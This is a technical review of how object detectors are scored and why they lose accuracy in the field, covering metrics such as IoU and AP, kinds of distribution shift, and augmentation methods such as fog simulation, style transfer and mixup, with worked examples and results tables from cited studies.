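# Data augmentation and edge-case handling in object detection: how far they close the gap between test and field performance

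## How object detectors are tested, and why they do worse in the field

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class and a confidence score. Plant breeders use detectors to count wheat heads, car makers use them to find pedestrians and traffic lights, and mine-clearance researchers run them on drone images. To build one, developers collect images, have people draw the correct boxes, train the model on most of the images and hold some back as a test. These test images come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training images. Images in the field often come from different ones, and the detector's accuracy on them, called its field performance, is usually lower.

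Developers try to close the gap between test and field performance in two main ways. Data augmentation makes new labelled training images by altering or combining existing ones. Edge-case handling deals with situations that are rare in the training data and that the detector gets wrong, even when the object's class is common. How much either helps depends on the measure used, so this section first explains how detectors are scored.

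### From boxes to a score

A predicted box consists of six numbers, which *Efficient Graph-Friendly COCO Metric Computation for Train-Time Model Evaluation* (2022) lists as the left, top, right and bottom coordinates, the class and the confidence score. The backbone is the part of the network that turns pixels into features, the numerical descriptions that the remaining layers use to predict boxes. Pretraining means training the backbone first on a large general dataset, often the photograph collection ImageNet. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller set of images for the specific task.

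A predicted box almost never coincides with the true one, so the test needs a rule for "close enough". The rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An IoU of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means a perfect fit. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67.

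Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for sorting detection errors, give the matching procedure. A detection counts as a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Each true object can match at most one detection, so a second box on the same car is a false positive however well it fits. Two ratios follow:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
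- recall = true positives / number of true objects

Both depend on how confident a detection must be before it counts. The test therefore sorts all detections by confidence and recomputes the two ratios each time it admits one more. Suppose the test images contain four bicycles and the detector returns five bicycle boxes:

| Detection, most confident first | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
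|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, using at each level of recall the highest precision achieved at that recall or above. In this example, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that, because the detector never found the fourth bicycle. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all classes.

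The standard test collection is COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues assembled from 328,000 images of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014). The COCO score averages precision over 101 levels of recall, ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and 80 classes (*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, 2023). The shifted box above would pass at four of the ten thresholds. Many papers report only the score at the 0.50 threshold, written AP50, which is higher than the ten-threshold average and not directly comparable with it.

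A single score averaged this heavily makes it hard to tell what a detector gets wrong. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) gives an example of several detectors with the same AP but quite different weaknesses. Bolya and colleagues sort errors into six kinds: wrong class, badly placed box, both at once, duplicate, background taken for an object, and missed object. Which errors matter depends on the job. A doctor can correct a sloppy box around a tumour but needs to know that the tumour exists, while a robot arm fails if it grasps a few centimetres off. In *Differences in Detection*, Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) compared two versions of one detector design, each with a different backbone, on COCO. One version had slightly higher mAP and clearly better recall, but the other still found objects that the first missed.

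A more basic limit, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), is that AP is meant for comparing algorithms and gives an engineer little information about the absolute performance of a particular configuration. AP summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, but a detector in a car or on a drone runs at only one. Researchers know this and report mAP anyway because everyone else does, as *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), a paper on underwater detection, openly acknowledges.

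### How accuracy falls when the images change

*SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting landmines on the surface of the ground, tested a range of current detectors on images like the training set and on images from different conditions. Every configuration lost accuracy when conditions changed, but the size of the loss varied a lot with the design. Most of the fast YOLO and RT-DETR models scored high on the ordinary test but were considerably sensitive to the change, while RF-DETR-L and versions of Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, kept more of their accuracy. The ordinary test score is therefore a poor guide to which detector will stay accurate in new conditions. Architecture and learned features explained more of the variation than parameter count did.

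A change of scene does not always reduce accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with real shifts, chosen because performance fell on them. It leaves out a version of BDD100K, a large set of American road images, split by location, because performance did not fall. The *WILDS* figures therefore show how bad a shift can get and should not be taken as typical.

Detectors can do worse in the field than in tests for three reasons, which call for different remedies. If x is an image and y is what it contains, p(x) describes how often each kind of image turns up, and p(y) describes how often each class does.

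A detector can do worse in the field because the same kinds of objects look different there than in its training images. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of images, p(x), differs between training and field, while the correct label for a given image, p(y | x), stays the same. Night driving is a clear example. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained a small YOLO detector on 40,000 daytime road images from BDD100K and tested it on night images, where it reached an AP50 of 31.8. The same detector reached 45.5 when trained on the same number of images, half of them taken at night.

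Class frequencies, p(y), can differ between training and field while the way each class looks, p(x | y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this **label shift** and use medical diagnosis as their model: a disease causes its symptoms, and it can become more common without the symptoms changing. Suppose that deer outnumber foxes nine to one in the training images for a wildlife camera, and that a deer and a fox are equally likely to show up as a blurred brown shape. Such a shape is then a deer with 90% probability. At a site where foxes outnumber deer nine to one, the same shape is a fox with 90% probability, but a detector that still relies on the training frequencies will label it a deer. Lipton and colleagues showed that one can estimate the new frequencies from a classifier's outputs, without any field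 labels, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible.

**Objects or situations absent from training.** Some field images have no counterpart in the training set. A familiar class can appear in a new situation. For example, a road dataset may include thousands of lorries but none lying on its side across two lanes. The class itself can also be missing. A detector with 80 classes has no output for any other class, so it will either ignore the object or mislabel it as one of the 80. Reweighting the training images cannot help, because none of them show the missing object or situation. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, add that some real-world variation is inherently unpredictable, which could mean that nobody can close this part of the gap completely.

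Real deployments mix the three. Koh and colleagues note that lighting, colour, angle, background, vegetation and the relative numbers of animals all vary from one wildlife camera to the next.

A detector's score can also fall simply because two teams label the same images differently. COCO's 5,000 validation images have about 37,000 labelled objects in the original version, and Theodoridis and colleagues counted 41,000 and 47,000 in two later re-annotations. A detector tested in the field against stricter labels than those it learned from will score lower even if the images are the same, and augmentation cannot fix that.

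### What 5,000 test images can tell about a rare condition

Even when the test images are a fair sample of the field, a good test score is weak evidence about edge cases, because the test set contains so few of them. If low sun shines straight into the lens in 1 image in 1,000, a test set of 5,000 images, the size of COCO's validation set, will contain about five examples, though by chance it could contain two or nine.

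At COCO's density of about seven objects per image, those five images contain about 37 of the 37,000 objects. If the detector missed all of them, overall recall would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point, well below what developers normally notice. Averaging over classes does not solve this problem. It gives a rare class the same weight as a common one, but when a rare condition affects a common class, such as cars in low sun, there are too few of those cars to have much effect on the score for all cars.

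Looking at the five images separately is only slightly better. A detector that failed on 45% of all such images would still get all five right about one time in twenty (0.55 to the fifth power is 0.05). A camera that records one image a second will record the condition about 86 times a day on average. To show that the failure rate is below a few per cent takes roughly a hundred examples of the condition. Because it appears in about one image in a thousand, finding that many requires 100,000 randomly chosen images or a deliberate search.

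### Measuring how much of the gap a technique closes

Papers usually report a technique's gain in points, which means little unless the reader knows how large the gap between test and field scores was. The share of the gap closed is more useful. It is the gain in field score divided by the original difference between test score and field score. If a detector scores 40 on its test set and 25 in the field, the gap is 15 points. A technique that raises the field score to 30 closes 5 of those 15 points, or one third of the gap.

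The measure assumes that the detector could in principle do as well in the field as on the test set, but the field images may be harder. A fairer upper limit is the score of a detector trained on field images. If such a detector scored only 34 in the invented example, the gap that a technique could close would be 9 points rather than 15, and the same 5-point gain would close more than half of it.

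How much this matters shows in the wheat data of Koh and colleagues. They fine-tuned a Faster R-CNN on photographs of European wheat fields and scored it by accuracy, meaning correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses. On held-back European images it reached 77.1. On fields in North America and Australia it reached 51.2, a raw gap of 25.9 points. They then swapped half of the overseas images into the training set, keeping its total size the same, and tested on the other half. The detector with overseas images in its training scored 63.3 there, and the purely European one 49.6. Only 13.7 points therefore came from the shift, about half of the raw gap. The remainder came mostly from wheat that is harder to pick out wherever the detector trained, for instance because the heads stand closer together. (The ceiling of 63.3 may be a little low, as Koh and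 colleagues concede, since that detector had to fit both continents' worth of images at once.)

The individual sites differ even more. In three of the four Kansas sessions, the European detector's accuracy was between 49 and 53, but adding overseas images to the training set raised it above 73, so the wheat there was unfamiliar rather than hard to detect. In Saskatoon the two detectors were within about a point of each other. At Maricopa in Arizona, where the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the heads, the overseas images raised accuracy in one session from 16.0 to only 34.7. A technique that achieved the same 18.7-point gain without any field images would have done all that could be expected of it, but would appear to have closed less than a third of the gap to the European score of 77.1.

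Xu's night-driving experiment allows the same calculation for an augmentation technique. Adding night-style images that a generative network had made from daytime ones raised the daytime detector's AP50 from 31.8 to 37.9. With the half-night training set as the ceiling, the technique closed 6.1 points of a 13.7-point gap, a respectable 45%. Replacing 5,000 of the 40,000 daytime images with real, labelled night images, without any generated ones, raised the score to 41.9 and closed 74% of the gap. Xu used a single random seed, so these percentages are approximate.

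A poorly trained baseline can also inflate the share of the gap that a method appears to close. Work on domain adaptation, which adapts a detector with unlabelled images from the field, has long measured results against a floor, set by a "source-only" detector trained without field images, and a ceiling, set by an "oracle" trained with field labels. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, found that earlier papers had routinely trained both reference detectors less well than the new method under test. Some of those papers reported doubling the source-only detector's score or even beating the oracle. When Kay and colleagues gave all the detectors the same architecture and training settings, no existing method beat the oracle and many did not beat the source-only detector. The poorly trained baselines tended to lack ordinary augmentation, among other things.

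The share of the gap closed is also unstable when the gap is small. The wheat detector's overseas accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across three training runs that differed only in random seed. A technique that gained 1.9 points would appear to close 14% of the 13.7-point gap, but that gain could come from the seed alone. Where a shift does not reduce accuracy, as with BDD100K's locations, the share is meaningless because there is no gap to close.

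To handle changes in appearance, developers transform single images (flips, colour changes, artificial fog), combine several images or paste objects into new backgrounds, and generate whole training images with simulators or generative models. To handle skewed class frequencies, they show the detector rare classes more often or give those classes more weight in training, and they usually test these methods on LVIS, a dataset with more than 1,200 classes. To handle situations missing from the training set, they search recorded data for edge cases and label what they find, and they add run-time checks to flag unfamiliar inputs that remain. The training methods all broaden what the detector sees before deployment, but Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that broader training data does not guarantee coverage of the conditions a detector will meet. Many of the published gains were measured on artificial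 fog and noise, so it is important to test on real changes of scene or style as well, using datasets such as COCO-O.

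## Transforming single images: geometry, colour, weather and style

The easiest way to train a detector on more varied images is to alter the ones people have already labelled. Each time a training image is used, software applies a random transformation to its pixels and recomputes the bounding boxes to match. A detector that goes through its training set twelve times can therefore train on twelve versions of each photograph. Nobody has to draw new boxes, and the finished detector runs no slower.

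Hofmeijer and colleagues divide the elementary transformations into geometric and photometric ones. Geometric transformations flip, rotate, shift, scale or shear the image. Photometric transformations change pixel values without moving any objects. They alter brightness, contrast or colour, add blur or noise, or blank out patches of the image so that the detector also trains on partly hidden objects.

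### What happens to the boxes

Bounding boxes stay valid after a photometric change, but the software has to move them after a geometric one, and how accurately it can do so depends on the transformation. For a horizontal flip, it can calculate the new position exactly. In an image 640 pixels wide, a box running from pixel 100 to pixel 180 ends up between 460 and 540.

Rotation is less tidy, because most detectors use boxes with horizontal and vertical sides only. The software rotates the four corners of the old box and draws the smallest upright box around them. For an angle θ between 0° and 90°, a box of width w and height h becomes

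- new width = w × cos θ + h × sin θ
- new height = w × sin θ + h × cos θ

When an image is rotated by 30°, the upright box that encloses a rotated 100 by 40 label measures 107 by 85, more than twice the original area, although the object has not grown. For an oval object that exactly filled the original box, the tightest upright box after rotation is only 89 by 61. The IoU between that tight box and the new label is 0.60, so a detector that placed its box perfectly would fail most of COCO's ten IoU thresholds. A detector trained on many such labels learns to draw boxes that are too big. If annotators have traced the outlines of objects, as they did for COCO, the software can rotate the outline instead and fit a tight box to it. Aerial datasets such as DOTA avoid the problem because their label boxes can themselves rotate.

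Cropping can also leave only a fragment of an object in the image. Suppose a crop leaves only 15 pixels of a lorry that was 200 pixels wide. The software clips the lorry's box to the edge of the crop, then either keeps or drops it. If it keeps the box, the detector learns that a strip of grey panel is a lorry. If it drops the box, the strip counts as background, and the training loss penalises the detector for finding part of a real lorry. Developers usually keep a box only if a minimum share of it is still visible, which limits both errors without removing either.

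A transformation can also make the class label wrong. A strong shift in hue turns a red traffic light green, and mirroring the image turns a "left turn only" sign into its opposite.

### Training on a neighbourhood of each image

Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n labelled images:

R(f) = (1/n) × Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its boxes and classes, f the detector and L the loss. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, proposed replacing each training example with a distribution over its neighbourhood, or vicinity. In data augmentation, the neighbourhood of an image is everything that the transformations can turn it into, and the vicinal risk is

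R_vic(f) = (1/n) × Σᵢ E_T [ L(f(T(xᵢ)), T(yᵢ)) ]

where T is a randomly drawn transformation, T(yᵢ) is the set of boxes and classes after the same transformation, and E_T is the average over all draws. Training never computes this average exactly. Each pass through the data supplies one draw per image, and over many passes the draws approximate it.

For augmentation to work, T(yᵢ) in the formula has to be the right label for T(xᵢ). It isn't when the transformed box is loose, or when a colour change turns a red light green but leaves its label as red. The neighbourhoods also have to extend towards the images that the detector will process in the field. Flipping a photograph taken at noon gives another photograph taken at noon, so training on flips doesn't teach a detector about night scenes.

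Developers must therefore choose which transformations to use and how strong to make them. Early automated methods used a lot of computing power to search thousands of possible recipes. RandAugment, which Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces the choice to two numbers, N and M. For each image, it picks N operations at random from a fixed list of 14, such as rotation, shear, contrast and sharpness, and applies them one after another, all at strength M. With N = 2 there are 14 × 14 = 196 possible sequences, but the developer only has to try a small grid of values for N and M. If the developer compares those values on held-back images from the training source, they will tend to pick the strength that suits those images, which may not be the right strength for the field.

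Later methods build on such lists of operations. AugMix blends several differently altered copies of one image. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls augmentation a dominant way to make models robust to damaged images, and lists successors to AugMix that mix styles, spatial deformations or frequencies. Adversarial augmentation searches for difficult alterations instead of choosing them at random. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, so the detector trains on harder versions of the image.

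### Simulating fog

When developers know what conditions to expect, they can compute them. The standard model of fog is

image = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × depth)

The scene is the clear image, the airlight is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera. t falls as the object gets farther away (depth, in metres) and as the fog gets denser (β, per metre).

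In dense fog with β = 0.02, a car 50 metres away has t = exp(−1) = 0.37. If the car has a brightness of 40, the road beside it 100 and the fog 220, the car appears at 40 × 0.37 + 220 × 0.63, or about 154, and the road at about 176. The difference between them shrinks from 60 to 22. At 10 metres, t is 0.82 and the difference is still 49, while at 150 metres only 5% of the contrast remains. The boxes stay the same because nothing has moved.

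The formula needs a depth for every pixel. Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, applies it at β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses a very similar equation to add clouds to aerial images, with the thickness of real clouds cut from satellite photographs in place of distance. The paper uses the clouds only for testing, but the same method could produce training images.

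Fog computed from an equation includes only the effects that the equation models. Real fog also leaves droplets on the lens, creates halos around headlights and changes who is out on the road. Generative models can add more of these effects by redrawing the whole photograph, but they may also change the objects in it.

### Borrowing the style of another image

Equations can't describe every condition. Style transfer is a more general method that keeps a photograph's layout and replaces its textures and colours with those of another picture.

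The usual method is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), from Huang and Belongie (2017). A pretrained network turns the photograph and the style picture into feature maps, which consist of many channels, each responding to some visual pattern. In every channel, AdaIN gives the photograph's features the mean and spread of the style picture's features:

AdaIN(x, s) = σ(s) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(s)

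where x is the photograph's channel, s the style picture's, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the photograph's channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the style's has mean 5 and standard deviation 2. A value of 2.5 lies one standard deviation above its mean, so it becomes 5 + 2 = 7. The strongest responses are still in the same places, but their overall level and range now match the painting. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered features back into an image.

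Training on street scenes repainted as watercolours may be useful, even though they look nothing like real roads, because networks trained on photographs rely heavily on texture. Repainting replaces the original texture with that of a random painting, which carries no information about the class, so the outline becomes the main clue. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on a repainted ImageNet and reported that the classifiers relied more on shape and were more robust to image damage.

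Another method skips the decoder and alters the statistics inside the detector during training. Fan and colleagues' version, as Hofmeijer and colleagues describe it, multiplies each channel's mean and standard deviation in the first few layers of the backbone by random factors centred on one, so it needs no second image.

Fourier mixing pursues the same aim by another route. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. Phase carries most of the layout, and amplitude most of the lighting, contrast and texture. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *FOUND*, give the steps:

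1. Transform the training image and a randomly chosen second image, and separate amplitude from phase in both.
2. Blend the amplitudes: new amplitude = (1 − λ) × own amplitude + λ × other amplitude, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.
3. Combine the new amplitude with the training image's own phase and transform back.

If a wave has amplitude 10 in the training image and 30 in the other image, λ = 0.25 gives an amplitude of 15. The original bounding boxes remain valid because the phase has not changed.

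Wang and colleagues draw the second image from the training set, which in their experiments contains only clear daytime scenes, so the blend never includes the spectrum of a real night image. Fan and colleagues raise this objection to all methods that borrow variation from other training images, since those images vary little if they all come from one source.

### Michaelis and colleagues' test of stylised training

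*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) established stylised training for detectors. It introduced three corruption benchmarks, which are test sets made by artificially damaging ordinary test images. COCO-C comes from COCO, Pascal-C from the older dataset PASCAL VOC, and Cityscapes-C from Cityscapes. Each applies 15 corruptions: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption is applied at five severities, giving 75 damaged versions of each test set.

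The main measure, mean performance under corruption (mPC), averages the detector's score over all 75. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the result by the score on clean images:

- mPC = (1/15) × Σ over corruptions of [(1/5) × Σ over severities of the score]
- rPC = mPC / clean score

Developers must not train on any of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, but they may tune their methods on four others, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. The 15 stand in for unforeseen conditions, so if a detector has trained on simulated snow, testing it on snow no longer shows how it would cope with such conditions.

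Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, then a standard detector, kept 60% of its score on clean images when tested on Pascal-C, 50% on COCO-C and 33% on Cityscapes-C, where many objects are small. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four newer detectors, three YOLO models and the transformer-based RT-DETR, on corrupted COCO images, and all four lost accuracy steadily as the corruption became more severe.

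Michaelis and colleagues restyled every training image using AdaIN style transfer at full strength, with styles taken from a large collection of paintings. They trained the same Faster R-CNN on the standard images, the stylised images, and both sets combined. PASCAL scores are AP50, and the others are COCO-style AP.

| Dataset | Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | standard | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
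| | stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| | combined | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO | standard | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| | stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| | combined | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes | standard | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| | stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| | combined | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Combined training had the highest mPC on all three datasets. It closed 24% of the gap between clean and corrupted scores on PASCAL, 21% on Cityscapes and 12% on COCO, where it also lowered the clean score by 1.7 points. A higher rPC does not necessarily mean a better detector. On COCO, training on stylised images alone raised rPC from 50% to 66% but made the detector worse on both clean and corrupted images, because the clean score fell by a larger proportion than the corrupted one.

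Using a better backbone improved results on COCO-C more than stylising the training images with paintings did. Replacing ResNet-50 with the largest ResNeXt model raised mPC from 18.2 to 23.4, and the clean score rose by about as much. Stylising only the pretraining images also helped, but less. In a separate comparison on COCO, the best version gained 0.7 points of mPC.

Averaging over severities is crude because the same severity number can stand for very different amounts of damage. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* by measuring how far each corruption moves an image from the original. Elastic distortion even changes the pixels less at severity 3 than at severity 1. It also shifts parts of objects while the benchmark leaves the boxes in place, so some of the apparent failure is a labelling error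 like the one careless rotation causes in training. Measuring damage in pixels would not solve the problem because, as Michaelis and colleagues point out, fog changes almost every pixel but leaves local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels and ruins detection.

### Why stylised training helped more in simulated fog than at night

Michaelis and colleagues also tested their detectors on Foggy Cityscapes and on real road images from BDD100K. With BDD100K, they trained on clear weather and tested on snow, or trained on daytime and tested on night.

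| Test images | Standard training | Combined training | Original gap | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fog, β = 0.005 | 30.2 | 32.2 | 6.2 | 32% |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.01 | 25.1 | 29.9 | 11.3 | 42% |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.02 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 42% |
| Real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 4.2 | 14% |
| Real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 12% |

The table omits rain because the standard detector scored almost the same in rain (27.6) as in clear weather (27.8). Many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads.

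Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic corruptions is connected to robustness to natural ones. The direction of their results supports this, since combined training, which adds images restyled as paintings, improved the score in every condition. But the benefit was smaller on real night images, where it closed 12% of the gap (one point of AP), than in the densest simulated fog, where it closed 42%.

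The likely reason is that the day and night test sets differ in more ways than the clear and foggy ones. Foggy Cityscapes has the same streets, cars and boxes as the clear test set, so the fog equation causes the entire gap. The equation mostly removes contrast and fine texture, and a detector trained on random textures depends less on both. At night, headlights glare, unlit objects disappear into the dark, and the camera adds noise and motion blur. Repainting a daytime photograph produces none of these effects. The night photographs also show different streets and traffic, and some scenes may be hard for any detector. Xu later trained a detector on night images, but Michaelis and colleagues did not, so it is unknown how much of the 8.5 points they could have recovered, and 12% may understate the method's success.

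They could not check whether the fog result holds in real fog, because BDD100K's validation set contains only 13 foggy images.

### Newer detectors and newer augmentations

*VFM⁴SDG* (April 2026) tested six augmentation methods on a much stronger detector, the transformer-based Co-DETR, adding them one at a time. Each version was trained on 19,395 clear daytime road images. Co-DETR alone reached an AP50 of 68.1 on clear daytime test images.

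| Test images | Co-DETR alone | Worst of the six | Best of the six | Share of the gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night | 50.4 | 47.9 | 52.0 | 9% |
| Fog by day | 43.4 | 42.1 | 45.2 | 7% |
| Rain at dusk | 40.8 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 25% |
| Rain at night | 18.3 | 17.8 | 23.1 | 10% |

The 9% on clear nights is close to the 12% that Michaelis and colleagues obtained with an older detector and a different method. Three of the six augmentations lowered the clear-night score. The last column also overstates what a developer could expect, because it uses the test results to pick the best method for each condition. A developer who chose one method in advance would have done best on average with NP, the channel-statistics method of Fan and colleagues. It had the highest score in both kinds of rain but closed only about 5% of the gap on clear nights and in fog.

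The fog result is surprising, given the 42% figure from 2019. The foggy images in this benchmark come from several datasets, and according to Wang and colleagues, some of the benchmark's fog and rain is synthetic. The test images therefore probably differ from the training images in camera and city as well as in fog, and a method that deals with the fog does not address the other differences.

These runs come from researchers promoting a rival method, and Kay and colleagues' experience with neglected baselines is a reason to treat the results with caution. The rival method trains the detector to match the relations that DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, finds between image regions, and feeds DINOv3's features to the detector. It reached 56.1 on clear nights, closing about a third of the gap. Scores have since risen further. *GIFT* (2026), which focuses on the geometry of the detector's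 learned features, reports 58.3 in fog and 65.9 in rain at dusk. These scores do not isolate the effect of augmentation, but they are well above anything the six augmentations achieved with Co-DETR.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with Fourier mixing, on the same benchmark but with a weaker detector, tests how often to augment. When they mixed the amplitudes of every training image, AP50 rose from 32.3 to 34.4 in rain at dusk but fell from 38.5 to 33.2 in fog. When they mixed only half of the images and added a regulariser, a loss term that keeps features of the same class close together, AP50 reached 38.9 in fog and 35.4 in rain at dusk. The regulariser alone had recovered only part of the loss in fog, so the unaltered images seem to matter. But no run mixed half of the images without the regulariser, so its contribution is uncertain. Michaelis and colleagues had also found that stylised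 images worked best alongside the originals.

Geometric augmentation gave mixed results on aerial images. He et al. applied 19 corruptions to DOTA and compared detectors trained with and without random rotation. For RoI Transformer, a region-proposing detector like Faster R-CNN, rotation raised mPC from 39.9 to 41.2, closing about 4% of the gap to its clean score of 76.1. For Rotated RetinaNet, which detects objects in a single step, rotation lowered mPC from 37.3 to 36.5 and the clean score by two points. Changing the network raised mPC more. RoI Transformer reached 47.8 with a ConvNeXt backbone of similar size, and its successor ReDet, whose layers are built to handle rotation without learning it from examples, reached 45.9.

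### Narrow gains and losses for particular classes

Most of what researchers know about the side effects of augmentation comes from image classification, where the model assigns one label to a whole image without locating objects in it. The findings may well apply to detectors, but that needs checking.

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained classifiers on distorted images. The classifiers beat human observers on the exact distortion they were trained on but did very badly on others. For instance, training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help with uniform white noise, though both look grainy to people.

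Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, placed augmentations and corruptions in a common feature space and found that classifiers improved most on corruptions that lay close to the augmentations used in training. On new corruptions chosen to be unlike those of the standard benchmark, recent augmentation methods lost much of their advantage. This weakens the rule against training on the test corruptions, because a developer can follow the rule, train with an augmentation that closely resembles a test corruption, and get a score that overstates how well the detector will handle conditions nobody anticipated.

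Augmentation that raises average accuracy can also lower it for individual classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found that adding random crops to the training of an ImageNet classifier cut its accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) examined such cases using better labels that allow several correct answers per image. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, appeared together in the same images or differed only in fine detail, and augmentation had shifted the classifier towards one of two similar answers. Part of the reported harm was therefore an artefact of allowing only one label per image, but some was real. Adjusting the augmentation for the affected classes improved their accuracy.

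Detectors show signs of the same effect. *VFM⁴SDG* reports results for SA-DETR, which adds style perturbation and other augmentation to the DINO detector (unrelated to DINOv3). On clear nights, mean AP50 fell from 46.0 to 45.3, a change most developers would ignore. AP50 for buses rose by 1.8 points, but for motorcycles it fell from 19.9 to 14.3. In rain at dusk, SA-DETR raised AP50 for motorcycles from 17.1 to 31.4. SA-DETR also changes the detector itself, so augmentation may not be the only cause.

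## Combining images and pasting objects into new backgrounds

Transforming a single image leaves every object in its original surroundings. A cow in a meadow is still in a meadow after a flip or a repainting, so a detector can still use the grass as evidence for the cow. That helps on test images from the same source, but it can make the detector miss a cow on a motorway. Mixup, mosaic and copy-paste combine several photographs into one training image, so objects appear next to things they rarely appear with.

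In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld and colleagues showed how strongly detectors depend on the rest of the scene. They cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another at many positions and ran standard detectors on the results. An elephant pasted into a living room went undetected at many positions. Pasted objects also changed what the detectors found elsewhere in the image. Adding a bear to one photograph, for example, made a detector report a kite it had not reported before.

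### Mixup

Mixup blends two whole photographs, like a double exposure. It began as a method for image classification. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Bag of Freebies for Training Object Detection Neural Networks*, adapted it to detection. The steps are:

1. Draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1.
2. Place both photographs on a canvas large enough for either, without stretching them, and fill the empty parts with black.
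3. Compute each pixel as λ × first image + (1 − λ) × second image.
4. Keep all the boxes from both photographs.
5. Multiply the training loss for each object by the weight of the photograph it came from.

Suppose λ is 0.7, the first photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and the second shows a dark car in front of a pale wall. Where the car (brightness 50) overlaps the lawn (brightness 150), the mixed pixel is 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 50 = 120. Where the wall (brightness 200) overlaps the lawn, it is 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 200 = 165. The car is still visible, but its contrast with the wall has dropped from 150 to 45.

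The mixed image has two boxes, one for the dog and one for the car. If the detector's loss is 0.4 on the dog and 1.0 on the car, the total is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.58. A mistake on the faint car therefore adds less to the total than the same mistake on the clearer dog. *Supervision Interpolation via LossMix* (2023) uses the same weights, λ and 1 − λ. *Mixup Regularization for Region Proposal based Object Detectors* (2020) objects that without these weights, the labels no longer depend on the mixing ratio. At λ = 0.95, training would then penalise the detector in full for missing a car with 5% of its original contrast.

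Classifiers usually train with λ close to 0 or 1, so one image is barely visible. Zhang and colleagues drew values nearer the middle, which keeps the objects in both images recognisable. On PASCAL VOC, this raised the AP50 of YOLOv3, a fast one-stage detector, from 81.5 to 83.5.

They also repeated the elephant experiment by sliding one elephant across one photograph of a room. The ordinary detector found the elephant in 43% of the frames, and the one trained with mixup found it in 94%. The share of furniture that disappeared from the detections fell from 8.2% to 1.3%. These effects are large, but the test image was a composite of two photographs, much like the images mixup produces, so the result may not carry over to real objects in unusual places.

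Zhang and colleagues noticed that mixup also lowered the detector's confidence on average. Such a change has little effect on AP, which depends only on the order of the detections, but developers who add mixup may have to lower the confidence threshold they use in the field.

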